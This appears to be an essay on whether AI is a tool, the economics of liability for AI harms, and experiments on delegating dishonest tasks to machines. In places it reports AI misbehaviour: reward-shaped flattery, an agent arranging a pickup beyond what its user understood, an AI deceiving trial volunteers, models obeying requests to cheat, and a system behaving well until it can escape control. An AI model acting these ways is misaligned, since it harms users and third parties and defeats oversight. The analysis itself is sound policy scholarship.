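Even a tool might not do what its makers intend. AISafety.info, which answers common questions about AI risk, argues in *Isn't AI just a tool like any other?* that the person using an ordinary tool does the optimising and can correct it from moment to moment, while an AI system does its own optimising. The system can therefore follow its instructions literally and miss their purpose, as Bengio warned.

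AISafety.info's *AI's goals may not match ours* describes modern AI as "grown". Programmers design a process that tries the system on each piece of training data and adjusts a vast quantity of numbers towards whatever worked best. Repeating this makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but nobody writes a goal into the system. Suppose that an agent earns points for completing tasks and loses them when a checker catches it breaking a rule. "Finish the task within the rules" and "finish the task without being caught" then score the same wherever the checker misses the violation. In those cases training cannot separate the two goals, and engineers cannot tell which one the agent learned by inspecting its numbers afterwards.

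*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a real case in which training often rewarded language models for flattering users. The result resembles a general impulse to flatter, which continues even when the user is at risk of psychosis. An engineer who could have written the goal directly would have had the models praise users only when it helped.

A chatbot that flatters people takes no action except to produce text, so it is a tool by Karnofsky's definition. The problem with training therefore affects advisers as well as agents. If people rate the advice, training favours advice that they rate highly, so the worry about appealing plans returns even if the system wants nothing. Training also undermines Karnofsky's assumption that programmers can separate the two steps, because a neural network does not normally hold a list of options and scores that its owner could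 print out. Such arguments cannot establish how often the gap between score and intention leads to serious harm.

### What companies have sold

According to AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals*, a developer can turn a planning tool into an agent simply by telling it to keep proposing actions that make some goal more likely, and to execute them. Several companies turned this idea into consumer products in 2026. Meta unveiled an agent called Muse on 8 September. Bell's *Meta reveals its AI agent* (2026) describes it as able to shop, send emails and plan trips on its own, and ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that it can also call customer service for its user.

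OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat. At first only customers on expensive plans could use Dots. The main obstacle OpenAI named was cost, which is falling. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots to $20-a-month subscribers in December, after cutting the computing power they need.

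So far companies have chosen to offer agents, as Gwern predicted, but it is less clear whether agents are also the better business. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, so the company may be selling agents before they are profitable.

These products still resemble tools in that users control some of their actions. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* told users of an earlier agent that "you're always in control", because it would request permission before any consequential action. This supports the claim that users are responsible, since a person who approves a step has chosen it. But the developer mostly decides which steps count as sensitive.

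An early incident with Muse, Meta's AI agent, shows that it can be unclear what a user has approved. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) describes a man who used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. It negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out the man's address and arranged a pickup, all without him realising that anyone was coming. Meta began an investigation, but at the time nobody could say whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on one he had already given. If he had given permission, he had in some sense authorised the visit, but he had not chosen it as a person chooses where to swing a hammer.

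### Building AI to stay a tool

People who accept all this can still treat "tool" as a design goal. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which *THE Journal* covered in September 2026, takes a moderate version of this approach. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In the server example, an agent that followed the code would not have obtained the missing tables.

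The code restricts agents but doesn't limit them to giving advice. Microsoft had also not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The problem described above will arise then too, because a document shapes a model only through what training rewards. If the scoring favours completed tasks and misses some of the workarounds, the model will learn behaviour that differs from what the code prescribes.

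In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of each answer's uncertainty. The system would try to describe the world accurately rather than please the person asking. This is close to Karnofsky's tool, but Bengio does not assume that advanced AI will take this form by default.

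He also answers the objection that agents will outcompete a Scientist AI. It could serve as a guardrail on an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. Developers could then sell agents and still have a non-agent check every step at machine speed. It is unclear whether anyone can train such a system to accurately predict harms unlike any it has seen, or who would make developers use it.

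### Latour's gun

Some writers think that "tool or agent?" is the wrong question. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, borrows an example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Latour argued that an action taken with a gun belongs to the person and the gun together, because a person with a gun can do and may intend things that the same person without one would not: "You are different with a gun in your hand." He therefore rejected both the gun control slogan that guns kill people and the opposing slogan that people kill people, which treats the gun as a neutral instrument.

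Singhal applies this to companies' safety policies, which describe the danger as a model that evades control or pursues its own goals. On this account, whatever judgment a model has comes from other people: those whose writing it learned from, those who rated its answers, and the staff who drafted its principles and decided how much risk to accept. The model is like a speed bump, which keeps slowing cars long after the engineer has gone home. When a model "goes rogue", it has overstepped a limit set by people who had not anticipated the circumstances, and blaming the model ignores the part people played.

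Singhal attributes the action to the whole combination but holds only people and institutions accountable, each according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. This is consistent with the tool view's claim that some human is accountable for AI, but not with its claim that this human is the user, because the developer usually knows more about the model and has more power to change it.

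The argument is better at showing that the machine shouldn't be blamed than at showing who should be liable. Millions of people wrote the text that a model learned from, and almost none of them could have prevented a particular failure. Singhal's own test of knowledge and authority would exclude nearly all of them, leaving the usual list of developer, deployer and user. Singhal's distinction between security and safety is more useful here. A locked-up gun is *secure*, but a society is *safe* from guns because of the laws, training and norms that govern their owners. By that definition Microsoft's code is security, since Microsoft sets the limits and judges whether its models stay within them.

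### When the agent hires a person

AI agents can also reverse the usual roles of person and tool. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes agents that hire people through online labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. The user supplies a credit card or a login, and the agent writes the messages, fills in the forms and pays. The site RentAHuman exists specifically for agents to hire people. Its listings have included photographing things, tasting food and meeting a man outside a club in Barcelona. Some users call the site a scam, while Krook treats it as a prototype.

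Krook warns of a crime divided into harmless-looking errands. One person rents a van, another collects a package and a third leaves it at an address, and none of them knows the plan. Criminal law has long treated unwitting helpers as "innocent agents". Someone who tricks a nurse into giving a patient poison has committed the murder, and the nurse was only the instrument. In Krook's case, software chose the steps and the hired people are the instruments, at least for the parts of the plan they do not know.

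A user who planned the crime is still responsible, like the poisoner, with an AI system and several strangers in place of the nurse. But Krook also considers a user who asks for something lawful and whose agent commits a crime while carrying out the request. In that case neither the user nor the errand-runners have criminal intent, and the law does not recognise intent in software. This is a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, except that here people both make the request and run the errands. Krook would fill part of the gap by holding users, and even the people they hire, strictly liable for commonly known risks, so that no one would have to prove they were careless.

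An AI's ability to hire people also weakens the idea that it cannot do much physical damage without robotic arms. An agent that can send messages and spend money can hire someone to drive a van. Someone could stop it by restricting its messaging or spending, and the user, the labour platform and the developer each control part of that access.

### What a tool by design would settle

If developers kept AI to Karnofsky's second instruction, every system would display its options and a person would take every step. The claim that AI is not a moral agent would hold, as it may for AI agents too. The claim that some human is responsible for the outcome would be much easier to defend, because a person would have performed each harmful act. The claim that the user is responsible would also be stronger, because the user in the server example would have had to read "exploit a weakness in the server"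 on a list and select it.

The claim that users are responsible would still fail where the user could not have understood the choice. The AI's summary may omit the one side effect that matters, or its plan may be too complex for anyone to check. People who receive good advice for months also tend to stop checking it, as drivers do with GPS directions. In these cases the user had only formal control over the decision, and whoever built and tested the AI was in a better position to find the flaw.

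Even if AI remained a tool, that would barely support the claim that holding users responsible is enough. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that even an AI that only answers questions, and works exactly as intended, would give its operator immense power that the operator might misuse. Someone who wants to release a pathogen doesn't need an agent if a tool will explain each step, and the harm is the same whoever carries out the steps. Good behaviour by users also wouldn't be enough to keep AI a tool, because turning a planner into an agent takes only a short program and one developer willing to sell it. Anyone who defends the tool view by arguing that AI will remain a tool therefore needs rules that bind developers before any harm occurs.

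## Economic models of liability when nobody can pay for the harm

The sufficiency claim assumes that users will take care to avoid causing harm if they know they will have to pay for it. Economists who study accident law have found that whether this incentive works depends mainly on how the harm compares with what the responsible person owns.

### The user who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed a person whose activity might cause an accident. Let *x* be the cost of the care she takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as she takes more care, and *H* the harm if it happens. Society bears the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

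x + p(x)H.

The person minimises her own costs instead. Under strict liability, she must pay for every accident she causes, careless or not. A court cannot take more than her assets, *A*, so she minimises

x + p(x) · min(A, H),

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two. If she can pay for the harm in full, the two expressions are the same, and the care that suits her also suits society. If she can't, extra care still saves society a share of *H* but saves her only a share of *A*, so she stops too early. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Shavell proves that people with little enough to lose take no care at all.

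Suppose a user who owns $200,000 runs an AI agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, perhaps by disabling a payment network. For $2,000, a specialist could restrict what the agent can reach, which would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000. That reduction of 9 in 100,000 would lower the expected harm to society by $900,000, but it would lower the user's own expected loss by only $18, because she can lose no more than she owns. If she thinks only of her own money, she would skip the precaution unless she owned at least about $22 million (2,000 divided by 0.00009).

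Liability also gives her too little reason to leave the agent switched off. Even with the precaution, running it costs society $102,000 ($2,000 for the specialist and $100,000 in expected harm), so she should run it only if the work is worth more than that. But her expected liability without the precaution is $20, so she will run it for any work that earns her more than $20. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

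The problem is milder under negligence, the rule that people pay only if they were careless, because taking proper care then removes the user's liability completely instead of making it less likely. In this example, that only lowers the assets she would need from $22 million to $20 million. The difference is larger for weaker precautions. If the $2,000 only halved the risk, she would need $40 million under strict liability and still $20 million under negligence. However, courts must then decide what proper care is, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

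The model leaves out conscience, and many people would spend $2,000 to avoid a small chance of ruining thousands of strangers. But their conscience would then be protecting the strangers, whereas the claim is that liability is enough to protect them.

### Prison

A person with no money can still be imprisoned, and Shavell lists criminal punishment among the possible remedies, though he notes that it is expensive for society to use. It does less to prevent accidents than one might expect, because the user in the example would be paying $2,000 to avoid a very small chance of prison.

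US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth their cost, according to the interviewer in AXRP's 2024 podcast *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. At that rate, a person would pay up to $900 to avoid a 9 in 100,000 chance of dying. So even if the state executed everyone whose agent caused such an accident, this user would have no selfish reason to spend $2,000.

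Prison deters deliberate attackers better than it deters people who risk causing an accident. Attackers intend the harm, so their chance of punishment depends on whether the police catch them, not on whether a rare accident happens. Most people who might consider an attack presumably have too much to lose, but prison is unlikely to deter those who expect to die or escape.

Civil liability is also weaker when users might escape detection. If victims can trace the harm to the right user only one time in four, the $18 incentive falls to $4.50. Economists often recommend multiplying the damages, here by four, so that wrongdoers pay the right amount on average. That works for a company that hides a small chemical spill, but it adds no incentive for a user who would already owe more than she has.

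### A million users

When a single failure could be catastrophic, the number of people who might fail becomes important. Suppose that each of *N* users has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of a million users has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 63%. If the threat of punishment removed nine-tenths of every user's risk, the chance would still be almost 10%. Getting it down to 1% would require removing 99% of each user's risk.

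Nobody knows whether one in a million is a realistic figure. For the worst harms, it may be close to zero for almost everyone, since few people have both the skill and the wish to cause them. Researchers would need experiments to measure how far AI supplies the missing skill. The users are also not independent, because a flaw in one widely used model exposes all of them at once. Disasters would therefore tend to cluster, with more quiet years and some much worse ones.

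The formula shows why the incentive problem gets worse as the risk is spread across more users. If each of a million users has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, it is worth spending up to $10,000 per user on precautions, or $10 billion in total. But a user with $200,000 has reason to spend only 20 cents, because they can't lose more than they have.

### Liability or prevention rules

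Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four tests for choosing between lawsuits after the harm and rules before it:

1. Do the people who create the risk know more about it than the government does?
2. Could they pay in full for the harm?
3. Might they escape being sued?
4. What does each system cost to run?

The invented citations in the Avianca lawsuit are an easy case for liability. The lawyers could pay, were easy to identify, and knew their own brief better than any regulator could. Courts also only have to deal with the few lawyers who file such briefs, while an inspector would have to check everyone's filings.

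Liability works poorly against the user with the dangerous agent, who could not pay for the harm and might escape being sued. The comparison of administrative costs is less clear. Inspecting a million users would be very expensive, which seems to favour liability, but inspecting the few companies that build the most capable models would cost much less. The best argument for liability is that a government usually knows less about a model than its developer does. But a typical user also knows less than the developer, so this is mostly a reason to make developers liable.

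Shavell thought societies were broadly sensible to leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) concludes that it is generally best to use both. Regulators lack the knowledge to set the right standard for every case, while lawsuits miss people who cannot pay or who escape suit, so each system makes up for some of the other's failures. This counts equally against the sufficiency claim and against replacing lawsuits with a regulator.

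### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

When either of two parties could prevent an accident, economists usually want the law to put the cost of the accident on the one that can prevent it for less. Lawyers can check the citations in a brief within hours, while a developer might spend millions and still not stop its model from inventing cases, so the lawyers should answer for false citations. With the dangerous agent, the developer may be the one that can prevent the harm for less. For example, a million users might each have to spend $2,000 on restricting their agents, a total of $2 billion, while the developer might be able to build the same restrictions into the product for $50 million.

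The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain easily, they will arrive at the same efficient precautions whoever is initially liable. A developer that had to pay for its users' accidents could charge careless users more, insist on safer settings or turn some customers away. But if users are liable and cannot pay for the harm, bargaining does not produce the same precautions. A user who stands to lose $200,000 won't pay a developer to prevent $10 billion of harm. For very large harms, it therefore makes sense to make the party with the most money liable first and let it pass the costs on. The drawback is that this favours big companies, which can absorb losses more easily than start-ups can.

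Developers and their customers already share some risks by contract, and some people who worry that lawsuits will stifle AI would extend this practice. AI systems acting for each side might negotiate separate terms for every job, with a hospital paying more for protection than a florist. Developers who took part would be shielded from lawsuits. This could work well where the likely victim is the customer. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, which leaves out others who may be harmed, such as shops that lose business when a payment network fails. Lawmakers could require the contracts to include compensation for these outsiders, though that would bring back much of the liability the scheme was meant to replace. Even the scheme's supporters do not expect it to deal with catastrophes.

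It is also not always clear who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that the rule of holding that party liable can fail when the parties cannot see each other's costs, because neither can then predict which of them a court will hold liable. A user may assume that the developer has blocked dangerous actions, while the developer assumes that the user is watching for them.

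Some computer scientists doubt that developers are well placed to prevent misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the danger of an output depends on context that the model often lacks. The same persuasive email may be marketing or part of a scam. They would therefore put most defences downstream of the model. For instance, an email provider that blocks malicious links protects people whether a human or a machine wrote the message.

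This is a good argument against relying on models to refuse bad requests, but it doesn't support the tool view much. Punishing scammers isn't enough, so people also need the email provider's filter, which blocks the link before anyone has lost money. The provider is neither the AI's user nor its developer.

The case for making the developer responsible is stronger where thousands of downstream organisations would otherwise have to build the same defences. Every hospital and water company needs its own protection against intruders, and an attacker can choose the weakest, whereas one safeguard at the developer covers everyone who uses its model. Agents also weaken the point about context. A company that runs an agent on its own computers, as OpenAI does with Dots, may be able to see which sites the agent visits and what it does there, which is much more than the text of one email. It could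 still miss a crime split across several services. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see how others use their copies, so downstream defenders have to prevent the harm.

### Companies that cannot pay either

Holding developers liable raises the same problem at a larger scale. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that AI companies are themselves judgment-proof against the worst harms. He cites estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina, which the richest developers might be able to pay, and of $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States, which none of them could.

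Suppose a company worth $500 billion could delay a new model by six months to test it further. The delay would cost $2 billion and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, preventing $10 billion in expected harm. But the company's owners can lose only the $500 billion, so the delay would reduce their own expected losses by only $500 million, and they release the model on schedule.

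If the worst possible harm were $400 billion instead of $10 trillion, the same company would pay for all of it and have the right incentive. So Quiggin and Kessler may well be right that liability can discipline developers over a very wide range of accidents, as long as courts hold them liable. It fails only when the harm exceeds what a giant company could pay, and whether such harms deserve special rules depends on how likely they are.

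An AI company's owners can also have a reason to prevent harm that the company could not pay for. Much of the company's value lies in expected profits, which a catastrophe might suddenly wipe out. The owners would lose that value, but the victims would not receive it.

Competition also discourages delay. Friedman describes a race in which a company that diverts money and computing power to safety risks losing the market to one that does not. He quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that they were coming whether he built them or not. In the example, if a rival used the six months to take a large share of the customers, waiting could cost the company far more than $2 billion. The delay might then be a bad deal for the company even if it could pay for every possible harm.

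### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to let people take dangerous risks only if they are insured for the full harm. For the user with the agent, a premium equal to the expected payout would be $1 million without the precaution and $100,000 with it. If the insurer can check whether she has restricted the agent, spending $2,000 to restrict it lowers her premium by $900,000, the same amount by which it reduces the expected harm. She then has the right incentives to restrict the agent, and to give it up if its work is worth less to her than the $102,000 she would pay for the restriction and the premium, even though she owns no more than before.

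Shavell points out that if a person with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses she would never have had to bear. Because most of the benefit goes to potential victims, she would not buy this cover voluntarily, and the law would have to compel her.

Insurance encourages her to take care only if the insurer can observe how careful she is. If it can't, it must charge careful and careless users the same, and because the policy protects her savings, she loses even the $18 incentive to take care. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of cover. If the insurer cannot observe how well the company trains its plant operators, the company may train them worse than it would if it were uninsured and had its own $200 million at stake. Insurers can verify safety equipment more easily than behaviour. This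 suggests that they could check an AI agent's permissions but would struggle to check how closely anybody supervises it.

The law could instead require anyone who takes the risk to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may exclude people who ought to be allowed to take part in the activity. For example, a chemical plant might have a small chance of causing losses of several million dollars, with an expected harm of $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who had less than that but was willing to pay the $100,000. A similar rule for AI could limit the field to a few very large companies.

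The law professor Gabriel Weil would require developers to buy insurance. Under the plan he describes on AXRP, a regulator would estimate the most harm a new model could do and set the amount of cover accordingly. The company could release the model once it found an insurer willing to sell that cover at a price it could afford. The requirement would help with companies whose leaders think the danger is imaginary, because those leaders would still have to convince an insurer, whose business depends on not underestimating risks.

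But insurers can run out of money too. Weil says policies currently tend to top out at around $10 billion, which would pay for about a thousand deaths at $10 million per life. In his paper, he assumed that insurers might eventually cover harms of up to a trillion dollars. He would start at $10 billion and raise the figure whenever a company showed it could buy more coverage. An insurer that promised to cover a $10 trillion catastrophe would be as judgment-proof as the developer. Compulsory insurance also fails to cover anyone who ignores the requirement, such as a person who runs an open-weight model at home.

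### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman proposes making the whole industry pay for whatever part of the harm one company cannot, an arrangement he calls shared residual liability. He models it on US state guaranty associations, which pay claims when a member insurer becomes insolvent. If there are five equally risky developers, each able to pay $400 billion, and one causes $1.2 trillion of damage, that developer pays its $400 billion and goes bankrupt. The other four pay $200 billion each to cover the remaining $800 billion.

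Victims receive three times as much as they otherwise would. More importantly, each company now stands to lose $200 billion from a rival's mistake, so it has a reason to watch its rivals and share safety techniques with them. The companies could agree on common standards and outside audits, and Friedman would offer them an antitrust exemption to do so. They could also set up a mutual insurance fund, as many of the largest American law firms have done, with better cover for members that follow stricter safety practices.

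Companies may become careless if others will pay for part of the damage they cause. Friedman's main answer to this objection is that competitors would pay only after the responsible company had spent everything it had, so its owners would be no better off than they are now. He is not sure that the company should always have to go bankrupt first, because it might be close to an important advance in safety, or less scrupulous buyers might pick up its staff and technology. Competitors could instead pay earlier and treat their payments as loans. At present the public bears the losses when a company is reckless. Friedman adds that if the scheme did tempt some companies into recklessness, their rivals would have more reason to restrain them.

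Dividing the bill fairly would be harder. Friedman suggests a formula based on measures such as computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they reflect a company's size more than how careful it is, so a large company that became much safer might still owe almost the same share. He warns that safety rules based on a fixed number of parameters can quickly go out of date, and his formula could too. Close monitoring would also require rivals to show each other work that they normally keep secret.

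Sharing liability among companies raises the limit on what they can pay but doesn't remove it. Five companies with $400 billion each can pay $2 trillion, which is a fifth of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

### Damages for catastrophes that did not happen

Weil tries to get round that limit by charging companies for a catastrophe before it occurs. *Your AI Breaks It?* starts from strict liability, which the law already applies to people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite. Ordinary negligence is too narrow for his purpose. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, it would probably ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, but not whether anyone should have released a system so poorly understood.

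Strict liability does not solve the problem of harms that nobody can pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that these make up most of the expected harm from AI. He proposes addressing them with punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been far worse, the company would pay for both the accident and the catastrophe it had risked.

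Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot find enough volunteers. Instead of reporting this, it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects, for which they can sue. But the case also shows that the company released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system of that kind might do much greater damage.

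To calculate the extra charge, let *q* be the chance that a system causes a catastrophe too big for anyone to pay for, *L* the size of that catastrophe, and *r* the chance that the system causes a smaller accident that a court can deal with. The company should expect to pay *qL* for the risk it has taken. It pays only when a smaller accident happens, so each of these must carry an extra

qL / r.

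For example, if a deployment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, its expected harm is $10 million. If one deployment in 1,000 leads to a smaller accident, the company must pay an extra $10 billion for each of those accidents, which averages $10 million per deployment. The company then faces the full expected cost of the catastrophe, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

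The extra charge also has to be hard for a company to avoid by preventing only the small accidents. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that measures which reduce only the ordinary harm would not lower the punitive damages a company should expect, unless they eliminated that harm entirely. If small accidents became half as common while the catastrophic risk stayed the same, the punitive damages for each would rise from $10 billion to $20 billion. Weil would also charge more for the kinds of accidents that companies can't prevent without also making the catastrophe less likely. These might include deceiving trial volunteers, but would not include putting a wrong date in a report.

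Courts would have trouble estimating these numbers because experts disagree about catastrophic risk by far more than a factor of ten. In this example, a tenfold error in *q* changes the extra charge from $10 billion to $1 billion or $100 billion. Weil replies in AXRP that juries already put figures on harms such as pain and suffering, and that they would hear experts from both sides. Juries need to be right only on average, because developers respond to the award they expect. Random errors would average out, but if experts generally underestimate the danger, awards will be too low.

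The economist Robin Hanson has suggested giving juries less discretion. He would list the ways an AI might become catastrophic and increase the damages by a set formula based on how many applied in the case. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that features such as self-improvement can be classified as simply present or absent.

Another option is a tax equal to the expected harm. In the example, the developer would pay $10 million at release whether or not anything went wrong, and almost any serious AI company can afford that. Taxes therefore avoid most of the judgment-proof problem. Weil favours a tax on carbon, because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but he opposes one on AI because nobody can yet measure how dangerous a particular system is before release. A tax based on size would charge careful and careless developers alike. An accident at least provides some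 evidence of how dangerous the system was. His objection also counts against compulsory insurance, because an insurer has to price the same unknown risk in advance.

Some companies could not pay the punitive damages either. A start-up worth $100 million can lose no more than that, so an award of $10 billion would give it only a hundredth of the intended incentive to prevent harm. Weil therefore combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance. The policy would have to cover the punitive damages, and the $10 billion in this example is the most that insurers tend to offer. Existing law would also need to change, since American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed ordinary compensation.

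Weil nonetheless thinks liability should come first. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the view of three other researchers that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. His main reason is Shavell's test of knowledge. A regulator has to know which precautions would make a model safe, and at present even the developers don't. Liability leaves the problem with the people most likely to solve it, and may persuade them to wait if they can't. He still advocated strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages in a talk at Harvard College (2026).

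He accepts that liability does some things poorly. It gives companies little reason to do safety research that mainly benefits others. It also cannot easily hold a developer responsible when its published model spurs rivals to rush out dangerous systems, because the chain of causes is too long for a lawsuit. Governments that build AI may be entirely immune from lawsuits.

The most serious gap concerns catastrophes that come without warning. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable harm. If there are only ten, each accident in the $10 trillion example would have to carry $1 trillion in punitive damages, which no company could pay. The kind of AI that worries him most may cause very few small accidents, because a system that understood its situation could behave well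 until it had a chance to escape human control. Courts would have nothing to punish beforehand, and afterwards there might be no working courts, or nobody left to sue. If small accidents turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new medicines.

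## Experiments on people who delegate to machines and supervise them

The economic models leave out conscience. A defender of the tool view can reply that most people take care because they feel responsible for what they do, regardless of how much a court could make them pay. When a machine does the work, this protects people only if users still feel responsible for the task they have delegated and are able to supervise it. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested both assumptions.

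### Leaving the cheating to the machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty with a die-roll task. A participant sees ten rolls, reports each result, and is paid one cent per point reported, up to 60 cents for ten sixes. The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it in one of three ways.

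| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports, from honest to all sixes | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

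In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a program used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The dial may make the last drop look larger than it was. It had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would be counted as dishonest six times out of seven. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

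Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's moral reluctance to lie. A participant who writes rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a two as a six, whereas one who turns the dial only has to ask for profit. The researchers infer this from what participants did. They also asked about feelings such as guilt and responsibility, but found no clear pattern in the answers.

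Other evidence about feelings is not much better. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports on 300 people who read about a legal decision in which an AI system played a small, medium or large part. As the AI's part grew, participants' sense of control fell from 5.1 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale, and the responsibility they gave the human fell from 5.6 to 3.9. However, the stories described how much authority the human had, so participants may partly have been repeating what they had just read.

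Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a chatbot and once for a human helper. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who asked the agent to do the right thing but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad." About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a similar share to that in the group that wrote rules. People asked the chatbot to cheat no more often than they asked the human. In another version of the experiment, where hiding income from a tax reduced a donation to the Red Cross, they asked the chatbot to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted the chatbot to declare 83% of their income and the human 85%. So cheating depended less on whether the helper was a machine than on how vague an instruction it would accept.

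Human helpers earned more if they did what the instructions intended, but they carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible. Four AI models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax version. A general reminder about fairness did little to stop most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message, worked best, though a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. The newest of the four models came out in 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But the experiment does identify a protection that people rarely notice, which is that an assistant may refuse to lie for a boss and so spare the people the lie would have hurt. Replacing the assistant with software removes that protection unless the developer has built the software to refuse.

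Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this for a game in which group members have to give up money to avoid a shared loss. The same paper cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computers were among the players.

### Dividing the blame

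Users who feel less responsible might still behave well if they expect others to blame them. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car driven jointly by a human and software killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, one by driving straight at the pedestrian and the other by failing to swerve away, participants blamed the human more.

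In the first two studies, the human received about 17 points more blame on a 100-point scale. When the researchers presented the crash as a realistic news report, the gap was 11 points in a sample of 375 and less than 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and Levine worry that juries will go too easy on carmakers, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. A gap of under 3 points is weak support for that. The second study gives more reason to worry, because participants gave the car or its maker 76 points of blame when the car drove alone but only 60 when a human was supposed to be supervising, although the software had made the same mistake.

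How much people blame the user of an AI agent depends largely on who chose the harmful step. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 people a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. If the user had asked for the hacking, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. If the user had only asked it to make money, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. This fits the philosophers' control condition and suggests that people would not put most of the blame on the user who only asked for medicine statistics. When the story also mentioned the developer, participants rated the user as less of a cause of the harm, but their rating of the AI did not fall. Experiments that leave out the developer may therefore overstate how ready people are to hold users responsible.

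In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an AI system's share of the blame, since courts cannot make the system pay. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two accident cases each and to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of those who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

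One juror first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After learning that the AI could not be blamed, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though none of the blame could now go to its product.

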